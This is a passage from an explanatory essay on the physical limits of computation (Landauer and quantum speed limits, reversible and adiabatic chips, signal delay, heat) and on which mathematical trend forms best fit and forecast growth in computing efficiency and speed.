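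The circuit also has to recover its electrical energy. An ordinary gate connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage, and all of the CV² ends up as heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually with the wire, little voltage is ever lost across the transistor. For a wire of capacitance C charged through a resistance R over a time t much longer than RC,

heat ≈ CV² × RC/t

so doubling the time halves the heat. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. Feynman's example was a machine that runs at a third of the speed, uses a third of the energy per calculation and therefore draws a ninth of the power. Three such machines match the original's speed with a third of its power, but someone has to pay for three machines. Leakage also prevents designers from slowing the circuit down indefinitely.

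An adiabatic chip must store the energy it recovers until the next cycle, usually in a resonator, where the energy swings back and forth. Ho and colleagues exclude adiabatic chips from their ceiling partly because designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive at matching times.

Feynman thought that people would use irreversible gates "for a very long time and perhaps forever", because they had so much room to improve. This is a good argument against using reversible computing to get past the Landauer limit any time soon. But a chip that recovers part of its switching energy, CV², would save energy even now, when CV² is still thousands of kT. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have simulated fully adiabatic circuits with this aim, according to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*.

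The main hardware results come from Vaire, a London company founded in 2021. In May 2025 it announced that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn 2025, in *Fortune*). Its test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. If these factors are the ratio of an ordinary circuit's energy use to that of Vaire's, they mean savings of 44% and 29%. The announced halving would then be close to the result for the capacitors alone, while the 30% would be the result for arithmetic.

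A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of progress at 40% a year. Vaire also made the chip with an old 22-nanometre process and limited its logic to adders and shift registers (chains of cells that pass bits along), because it had put most of its effort into the resonator. The company told eeNews Europe that its second chip would focus on logic and aim to be competitive in power, performance and area. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the hardware so far as proof of concept. The chip recovers more energy than its recovery circuit uses, but its savings are still thousands of times too small to test whether reversible logic can beat the Landauer limit in practice.

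## Physical limits on operations per second

The limit on computing speed depends on what counts as a computer. A single switch, a chip, a kilogram of matter and all the world's machines together have very different limits, and only some of these come from quantum mechanics.

| Computer | Rough ceiling | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| A switch holding one electronvolt | 10¹⁵ flips per second | Quantum mechanics |
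| A CMOS chip drawing 1 kilowatt | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Power |
| All CMOS chips together, drawing 120 gigawatts | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | Power |
| A kilogram of matter, with all its energy in use | 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | Quantum mechanics |

An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The two CMOS rows are for FP16 and assume that chips reach 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The 120 gigawatts is only an example, about as much as US industry uses.

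### How fast anything can change

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998 that a physical system needs a minimum time to reach a new state that a measurement can always tell apart from the old one. If the system's average energy is E above the lowest it can have, then

t ≥ h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second, or 6 × 10³³ per joule. The proof is short.

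1. A quantum state combines components with definite energies Eₙ, in proportions that add up to 1. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, Eₙ/h times per second.
2. After a time t, component n has turned through an angle x = 2πEₙt/h. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only if the weighted sum of the cosines of these angles and the weighted sum of their sines are both zero.
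3. For any x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Adding this up over all the components gives: sum of cosines ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π) × sum of sines.
4. When both sums are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be less than h/4E.

A system can reach this rate by alternating between two states, but a system that passes through a long series of different states can reach only half that rate, about 3 × 10³³ changes per second per joule.

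E is the energy that the system holds, not the energy that it turns into heat. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes a logic gate that takes energy from a battery, uses it to perform the operation and then returns it. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the Landauer limit, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit but doesn't restrict how quickly the bit can be erased.

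Chips run far below the quantum limit on speed. One of today's best transistors switches with about 31 attojoules, enough energy in principle for 2 × 10¹⁷ flips a second, which is about a hundred million times the H100's clock rate. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) attributes the gap to the millions of electrons that each gate has to move. That seems too many for the transistor itself, since the capacitance given in the paper would hold only about 600 electrons at one volt, but the paper is right that a chip uses many electrons to store a bit that one particle could store.

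Switches reach other limits before the one set by the theorem. According to *Multi-petahertz electron interference in Cr:Al2O3 solid-state material*, conventional transistors can't go beyond the terahertz range (10¹² cycles per second) because of the time they take to respond to an electric field. Some physicists hope to control electrons with light instead, at the 0.3 to 1 petahertz (10¹⁵ cycles per second) mentioned in *The speed limit of optoelectronics*. Even at one petahertz, the theorem would require a switch to hold only about 40 kT of energy, less than the roughly 100 kT that reliable logic needs anyway.

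Ness, Lam and colleagues (*Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, 2021) tested the theorem on atoms in traps made of laser light. They put each atom into two internal states at once and shifted the trap for only one of them, so that one copy of the atom moved while the other stayed still as a reference. They then made the copies interfere to measure how much the moving one had changed. In 34 combinations of starting state and shift, no atom changed faster than the theorem allows. In most of them, however, the stricter limit was an older one from Mandelstam and Tamm, which depends on the spread of a system's energy instead of its average.

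### A kilogram of matter

The first well-known estimate of this kind is older than the theorem. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. He supposed that a computer represents bits with its energy, which is at most mc² for a computer of mass m. He argued from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that two energy levels must differ by at least h/Δt to be told apart in a time Δt. The machine can then handle at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ per gram, which he rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷.

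Bremermann wanted to show that no computer could ever be fast enough to solve every problem by trying all the possibilities. He estimated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves.

His reasoning was weak because, as Lloyd explains, the uncertainty principle limits how fast a state can change, not how quickly one can measure its energy. But Margolus and Levitin's theorem leads to a similar formula, 4mc²/h, which gives a limit four times as high as his.

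The Margolus–Levitin theorem states that a system's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its energy. In 2000 Lloyd used it to calculate the maximum speed of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise this limit, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and slows down in proportion.

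To reach this speed, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a plasma at about a billion degrees. Reversible logic would avoid the heat from erasing bits, but the laptop would still have to correct errors and expel the discarded information. Lloyd calculates that it could tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

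He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. With about 10²⁵ nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, it would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This seems a more sensible ceiling for anything we might build, though it's still about 4 × 10²⁴ times the FP16 speed of a B200.

According to Lloyd, some devices already run at the quantum limit, including small quantum computers that store bits on nuclear spins. But these computers are slow, because the energy used to flip each spin is tiny. Almost all of their energy is in the form of mass and isn't used for computing.

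Lloyd's figure has not been proven to limit every possible computer. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, challenged the assumption that each step of a program must take the machine to a new distinguishable state. He designed a quantum computer with a counter that records which step it has reached. The counter starts spread over many steps at once and moves through the program like a broad wave, so the machine's state at any moment overlaps heavily with its state just before. The machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, however long the program is. Longer programs can therefore run more steps per second per joule.

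The counter grows with the program too, so Jordan concludes that a true limit on speed also requires limits on information density and signal speed. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports the same conclusion. The objection makes little difference to ordinary chips, where each operation leads to a distinguishable state.

### How long growth could last

Lloyd calculated that if exponential growth continued, which he thought "highly unlikely", computers would take 250 years to close the gap of forty orders of magnitude between the laptops of 2000 and the ultimate laptop. Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, so he was assuming one about every 1.9 years. Starting from the B200, with speed doubling every 2.3 years, it would take about 270 years to reach the ultimate laptop, or 190 to reach the ordinary-matter version. Treating each FLOP as a thousand elementary operations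 would shorten either estimate by 23 years.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman found a limit that applies to any civilisation, however large its computers. They assumed that a constant dark energy will keep accelerating the expansion of the universe. Distant matter then eventually recedes too fast for any signal to return, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They imagined self-replicating machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home, and calculated that the total energy collected would be about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

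The boundary beyond which signals can't return also gives off extremely faint radiation, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A computer can't stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. Assuming that each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy to process at that temperature, Krauss and Starkman calculate that the civilisation could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in the whole future of the universe. They conclude that Moore's law, by which they mean the growth of computing power, can't last more than 600 years.

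They don't show how they convert bits to years, but 10¹²⁰ is about 400 doublings, which take 600 years at 18 months each. That amounts to starting from a single bit. If all of today's computers together perform about 10²² operations per second, which is a rough guess, and each operation processes one bit, only 300 doublings remain, which would take 450 years. A tenfold error in the guess would change this by five years.

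The argument depends on dark energy staying constant. If it grew stronger, the limit would be much lower, and if it faded away, there might be no such limit. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) considers both this estimate and Lloyd's too loose to affect practical computers, though he misquotes Lloyd's as 150 years. His conclusion is surely right, because signal delay and heat constrain computers long before either limit would.

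### Signal delay

Light travels six centimetres during one tick of a 5-gigahertz clock. Electrical signals in semiconductors travel at 3 to 30% of the speed of light, according to *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), so they cover between 2 and 18 millimetres per tick. Markov notes that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle. At one petahertz, even light would travel only 0.3 micrometres per cycle, so a switch that fast could exchange signals only with its closest neighbours within a cycle.

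Signal delay limits how quickly distant parts of a machine can finish one job together, but not the machine's total number of operations per second, because the parts can work on different things. Markov describes a result Fisher published in 1988. In t steps, a signal can reach at most about t³ processors in three-dimensional space, and each can do at most t steps of work, so the whole machine can do at most about t⁴ steps of work. A job that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about a thousand steps on any parallel machine, and at least about ten thousand on a flat one, where a signal reaches only about t² processors. These figures ignore constant factors, so only their rate of growth is reliable.

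Communication may limit the training of AI models much sooner. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with chips like the H100 and current methods, training runs of more than 10²⁸ FLOP would leave much of the hardware waiting for data. Runs of more than 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible because of delays, however many chips the developer bought. The largest runs of 2023 used nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, so the second limit was about 100,000 times as high. Better chips and training methods could raise both limits.

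### Speed under a fixed power budget

A machine that receives P joules per second and uses at least e joules per operation can't sustain more than

operations per second = P/e

Computing speed equals energy efficiency times power, so at a fixed power, the minimum energy per operation sets the maximum speed.

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation turns about 10⁻¹⁶ joules into heat per logical operation. A 1-kilowatt chip made of such transistors can therefore perform at most 10¹⁹ logical operations per second. The B200 draws about 1 kilowatt and performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, so each FP16 operation could use about 4,400 logical operations. That is a plausible number for a multiplier and the circuits around it. At the central CMOS estimate, a 1-kilowatt chip would be about 130 times as fast as the B200. At the Landauer limit, a 1-kilowatt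 chip could erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second.

The quantum limit would hardly constrain even that last machine. It would need to hold only about 60 picojoules of energy to make 3.5 × 10²³ changes per second, and its power supply delivers 1,000 joules every second. By contrast, if Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

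Cooling can limit a processor's power before the electricity supply does. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006) considers switches one nanometre across that run at 100 gigahertz and each lose a tenth of an electronvolt per cycle. A square centimetre of them would give off 160 kilowatts, about as much as 230 H100s. Air can remove only about 400 watts from a processor, so an air-cooled design would have to run the switches 400 times slower or keep only one in 400 switched on.

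According to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), the speed of a conventional computer grows in proportion to its surface area, because heat has to leave through the surface. A computer with ten times the radius has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the speed. Beyond a certain size, only an outer shell can compute, and the inside has to stay idle or serve as memory.

Reversible computers do better because they release less heat per operation when they run slowly. If each unit of volume works at a rate r, the heat per operation is proportional to r and the total heat per second to Vr², where V is the volume. The heat that can escape per second is proportional to the surface area A, so the maximum r is proportional to √(A/V) and the maximum total speed, Vr, to √(AV). A reversible computer with ten times the radius is therefore about 316 times as fast. Earley shows that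 no sustained computation can scale better than this until gravity starts to matter.

### Why the two trends don't share a limit

Total computing speed can keep growing after energy efficiency stops improving. If every chip reached the CMOS ceiling, 120 gigawatts would support 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and speed would rise in proportion to power. With power growing 7% a year, speed would still double about every ten years as people built more chips and power stations, but each operation would use as much energy as before. Delays might prevent a single calculation from using all the machines, but separate calculations could run on different machines.

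A single machine can also trade speed for energy efficiency, or the reverse. A reversible circuit saves energy by running slowly, whereas getting the most speed out of a machine means using more energy on each operation, as today's servers do in turbo mode. We therefore can't infer when the speed trend will end from when the efficiency trend will end unless we also know how much power people will be willing and able to supply.

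## Do the trends share one mathematical form?

The arrival dates calculated so far depend on speed or efficiency continuing to double at fixed intervals until it reaches a ceiling. Several other curves look much the same on a logarithmic chart of past data but differ greatly when extended into the future.

| Form | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | x = x₀e^(gt) | Constant |
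| Exponential with a break | growth rate g₁ before year τ and g₂ after it | Changes once |
| Hyperbola | x = C/(t* − t)ⁿ | Shrinks in a straight line, reaching zero at t* |
| Double exponential | ln x = a + be^(kt) | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year |
| Logistic | x = L/(1 + Ae^(−gt)) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens without limit |
| Wright's law | x = BQʷ | Depends on how fast production grows |

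Here x is speed or efficiency, t is time in years, L is a ceiling and Q is the number of units ever made. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

The hyperbola and the double exponential both describe accelerating growth, but only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, if a doubling time fell from ten years in 1900 to two years in 2000 (invented figures), it would reach zero in 2025 on a hyperbola. On a double exponential, it would be 16 months in 2025 and would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

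### Wright's law and Sahal's point

Wright's law is the only one of these forms that does not depend directly on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) generalises the law to cheapness, speed of production or some measure of quality. If cost is inversely proportional to the square root of cumulative production, it falls by 29% each time cumulative production doubles, whether that takes a year or a decade. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

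In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law can look exactly like an exponential in time.

1. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so Q = Q₀e^(rt).
2. Substituting this into Wright's law gives x = BQ₀ʷe^(wrt).
3. This is a constant exponential with growth rate g = wr.

If Sahal is right, one can predict w by dividing the growth rate of performance by that of cumulative production. In the data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the cost of American cars fell at a logarithmic rate of 7.6% a year while cumulative production grew at 2.7%, so w should be about 2.8. A direct fit of Wright's law gives 2.83.

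*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) makes the same comparison for 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted values of w were close to those Sahal's formula predicts.

A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production causes progress. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) plots price against cumulative production, apparently for transistors. A power law with w = 0.62 fits the points with an R² of 0.994, but Magee argues that time is the more fundamental variable.

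Wright's law and a constant exponential give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. In a hypothetical case, a chip's efficiency is proportional to its cumulative production, and both have been doubling every two years. If yearly production then stayed at its current level, Wright's law would predict only a 4.5-fold rise in efficiency over the next decade, while a constant exponential would predict a 32-fold rise. Nagy and colleagues could not test such cases properly because their database had too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially.

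AI chips may eventually provide a test, since their sales have grown unusually fast since 2023. Under Wright's law, the boom should have made each new generation improve faster. Through 2024, there was little sign of this in efficiency at 16-bit precision. Apart from a one-time gain from tensor cores, it grew at about the same rate after 2020 as before. But the boom had only just begun. AI chips also share their manufacturing technology with phone and PC chips, so the production relevant to Wright's law may have grown much less than sales of AI chips.

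### Fits to a century of data

Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, group technologies by what they do, so punch cards, magnetic tape and disks all belong to one series for information storage. In a database covering more than a hundred years, information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 to 4 years, while energy technology improved by 3 to 13% a year. Koh and Magee describe both trends as exponential, with no clear levelling off and no sudden jumps when one technology displaced another.

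In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the information-technology data and rejected an exponential with a constant rate. Their six series covered storage density, data transmission speed and calculations per second, plus a cost-based version of each. Five of the six went back to the nineteenth century. Each series included only record-breaking devices, so the researchers didn't need data on every ordinary machine.

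Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale, a method that treats each point's distance from the line as independent of its neighbours'. In reality, a machine well above the line usually has successors above it too. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and then fitted a more flexible curve:

x = [1 + λ(a + bt)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches an ordinary exponential, and when λ is negative, it is a hyperbola. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant margin.

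They also tried a double exponential and an exponential with one break, placed at whatever date fitted best. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. The differences were too small to settle which curve was right, and the dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were far too uncertain to be useful.

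The case against a constant exponential is convincing, because both the hyperbola and the broken exponential fit every series significantly better. The evidence for continuous acceleration is much weaker, because a single break in the 1940s, like the one Nordhaus found, would also make a long series bend upwards and give a negative λ.

Later data also count against acceleration. Under hyperbolic or double exponential growth, doubling times would keep getting shorter, but the doubling times for energy efficiency and for the speed of the fastest supercomputer have lengthened since the 2000s. The speed of leading AI supercomputers has grown faster, but mostly because they use more power.

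The growth rate of computing speed per dollar has changed several times. According to AI Impacts, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for a tenfold rise in MIPS per dollar, and 6.5 to 9.2 years for the same rise in floating-point operations per dollar. It also reports that growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold rise every 3.5 years.

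This recent rate is well outside the interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years, but the two are consistent because the interval describes the uncertainty in the average slope over the whole record. It is a poor guide to how fast growth will be in the next decade, and a forecaster who used it as an error bar would be far too confident.

The parts of a computer don't all follow the same curve either. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Muehlhauser and Rieber, gives examples. The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories and prices rose. Computations per dollar kept growing exponentially throughout these changes.

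Speed and efficiency share a mathematical form only under certain conditions. If power grows at a constant percentage rate, exponential growth in efficiency produces exponential growth in speed. But if efficiency levelled off along a logistic curve while power kept growing at that rate, speed would keep growing, eventually at a slower exponential rate.

### How well the curves forecast

A curve that fits the past closely may still forecast badly. Researchers test forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data up to some past year, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecast with what happened.

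Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 for the unit costs of their 62 technologies, using records 10 to 39 years long. They tested six formulas. Three were an exponential in time, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. In a fourth, from Goddard, cost depends on yearly production, as it would if all progress came from economies of scale. The other two combined cumulative production with either time or yearly production.

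Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the exponential was nearly as accurate. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's formula, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its extra flexibility had let it fit the noise. Its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law had an advantage in this test because its forecasts used the amount that manufacturers actually went on to produce, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* makes a similar comparison and finds that the errors of the two methods are highly correlated, as one would expect from Sahal's argument. Agreement between the two forecasts therefore adds little confidence.

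Replacing production with other measures of effort does not clearly help. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) studied 28 kinds of technology. An exponential in time fitted all 28 well, with an R² above 0.7, whereas a power law based on the number of patents had an R² below 0.5 in nine of them. The paper adds that even the best exponential fits are imperfect. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) emphasises that growth rates also differ greatly between technologies. Knowing that technologies share a form therefore does not let us predict how fast a particular one will improve.

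In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how quickly forecasts become less accurate. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises expected costs in every later year. Forecasters who extend an ordinary trend line assume instead that costs return to the line after every shock, which makes distant forecasts look much more certain than they are.

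If the typical shock has size K, and a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second, which grows faster, comes from uncertainty about the true slope. When the slope is estimated from only five yearly changes, this uncertainty accounts for four-fifths of the squared error in a 20-year forecast. With 37 changes, it accounts for about a third.

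Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of prices. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. The table applies their corrected formula to the price of transistors, using 37 yearly changes and their estimates of the trend and the size of the shocks.

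| Forecast | Expected fall in price | Typical error | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 years |

Transistor prices fell so fast that an error of a factor of six shifts the date by less than four years. Such errors matter more for technologies that improve more slowly. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year for over three decades, and the method still gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

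These results support exponential forecasts over a decade or two, with some reservations. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longer periods, though the evidence for this bias is clear only beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period of their data. A forecaster halfway through that period couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so the test probably makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is.

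Both hindcasting studies measure the cost of technologies, including transistors, memory chips and disk drives, and neither tests operations per second or operations per joule. The random-walk model also has no ceiling, so if applied to energy efficiency it would eventually forecast efficiencies beyond the Landauer limit. Its error bars reflect the kinds of surprise that occurred in the records of 53 technologies, very few of which were close to a physical limit.

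### Technology jumping

Magee thinks progress is exponential because engineers build on what they already know, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached. He prefers this simpler explanation to the popular one that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers used it as a target. He counts more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and Moore's was the only one anyone had predicted, so he doubts that a target explains the exponential form. His argument about the form is reasonable, although a shared target may still have affected the pace of the chip industry.

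Proportional growth can't explain why progress continues when a technology approaches its limits. Kurzweil and others answer that engineers switch to a new technology. On this view, each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then flattening. Companies switch when the old technology starts to flatten, so the steep sections together look like one long exponential. Examples include the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors and, in the microprocessor era, from faster clocks to multiple cores. Sales help sustain this sequence, because revenue from each generation of chips has to pay for the next, more expensive factory.

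The long record supports part of this. Computing kept improving through several changes of technology, so no single device accounts for the whole trend. Koh and Magee found that information storage and transmission also kept improving through such changes.

But a chain of S-curves produces a steady exponential only under special conditions. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling R times as high as the last, and a jump happens every D years. The long-run growth rate is then

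g = ln R/D

If each ceiling is 1,000 times as high as the last and jumps come every 15 years, performance doubles every 1.5 years. If the next jump takes 30 years, the doubling time rises to three years. Predicting growth therefore requires knowing when the next jump will come and how high the next ceiling will be, and the theory provides neither. It assumes that R and D will resemble their past values, which is also what someone assumes when extending the straight line.

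History gives little reason to expect such regularity. The change from mechanical calculators to electronics in the 1940s greatly increased the growth rate of computing speed. The move to multiple cores came just as clock speeds levelled off, but efficiency has since grown much more slowly than before.

Defenders could reply that the theory predicts only continued exponential growth, without specifying a rate. That makes it hard to refute. It is also unclear what counts as a jump. Almost all digital chips have used CMOS since the mid-1980s, so if a jump means a new kind of switch, there hasn't been one for forty years. If it includes multiple cores, accelerators and tensor cores, there have been several, and one can nearly always find a jump afterward to match a period of fast growth.

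A more useful version would name the new technology and compare its past rate of improvement with that of the existing one. Suppose a new kind of switch is 100 times less efficient than CMOS, but its efficiency doubles every 1.5 years while that of CMOS doubles every 2.6. It would catch up in about 24 years. Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate the probability that one technology will overtake another by a given date. In their example, solar panels start at three times the cost of an alternative whose price stays level on average, and have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years.

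This calculation can fail, but it makes a testable prediction. It requires several years of measured progress from a challenger technology, and neither tunnelling transistors nor reversible chips have such a record yet for energy per operation. Technology jumping therefore describes past transitions reasonably well but does not yet predict the next one.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

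If growth will eventually level off, one might hope to find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the data. This works only when the ceiling is already close. On a logistic curve,

growth rate = g(1 − x/L)

so growth slows by exactly the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The level of the curve also falls short of the original exponential by that same fraction. The table takes an efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years at the start.

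| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time | Shortfall from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1/207 | 2.61 years | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.9 years | 10% |
| 50% | 5.2 years | 50% |
| 90% | 26 years | 90% |

The top row corresponds to the H100 and the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling. At that point the ceiling has lengthened the doubling time by less than five days. No dataset is nearly accurate enough to detect this. The 95% interval for the doubling time after 2000 is 2.1 to 3.3 years, so the growth rate is uncertain by more than 20% either way, which is over forty times the effect of the ceiling.

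A ceiling ten times higher would slow growth by 0.05% instead of 0.5%, so the data couldn't distinguish between the two or show that a ceiling exists at all. Even halfway to the ceiling, the logistic curve is only a factor of two below the exponential, which is less than the usual scatter of machines around the long efficiency trend. Data from many machines can reveal a bend that data from one can't, but only once the growth rate has changed substantially.

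With 2.6-year doublings from 2022, growth along this logistic curve would have slowed by 10% by about 2034. The curve would reach half the ceiling in 2042 and 90% of it around 2050. The plain exponential would have reached the ceiling by 2042. A forecaster would have clear statistical evidence of the ceiling only after much of the remaining improvement had happened.

A logistic curve fitted too early can badly misestimate the ceiling. Magee reports that a logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data puts the ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. Moore's own forecast for 1975 was about 65,000, and by 2008 chips had reached about a billion. The fitted ceiling was too low by a factor of at least 100,000 because small irregularities in a few early points had determined it.

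The slowdown in energy efficiency after 2000 was large enough to measure, so it can test the idea that all the data lie on one S-curve. The doubling time rose from 1.57 to 2.6 years, so growth fell to 60% of its earlier rate. If a single logistic curve caused this, then

1 − x/L = 1.57/2.6 = 0.60

and computers had reached about 40% of their ceiling. Since 2.6 years is an average for 2000 to 2009, this share would apply to the middle of the decade. Continuing along the same curve, efficiency would have reached roughly 83% of the ceiling by 2009, leaving room for a further gain of only about 20%.

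Servers tested with SPECpower became about five times as efficient between 2009 and 2016. These were ordinary machines without accelerators, so a switch to specialised chips can't explain the gain. The efficiency record for supercomputers rose 29-fold between 2012 and 2024. Both gains are far larger than the logistic curve would allow.

A single S-curve doesn't fit even with the smaller estimate of the slowdown, a doubling time of about 1.8 years after 2000. The same calculation would put computers at 13% of their ceiling in the middle of the decade and about halfway there in 2009. That would have left room for only a twofold gain, but servers improved by more than that afterward. Switching between the two estimates of the slowdown also changes the estimated ceiling about threefold, so such calculations are sensitive to the estimated doubling time even when the slowdown is visible.

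The later growth rates also don't fit a logistic curve, on which each doubling takes longer than the last. Supercomputer efficiency doubled every 2.3 years on average from 2008 to 2023, when logistic growth would have almost stopped. A change from one fairly steady rate to a slower one fits the data much better. Growth slowed because supply voltages had nearly stopped falling, which removed one source of improvement. Other sources continued, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate the final ceiling.
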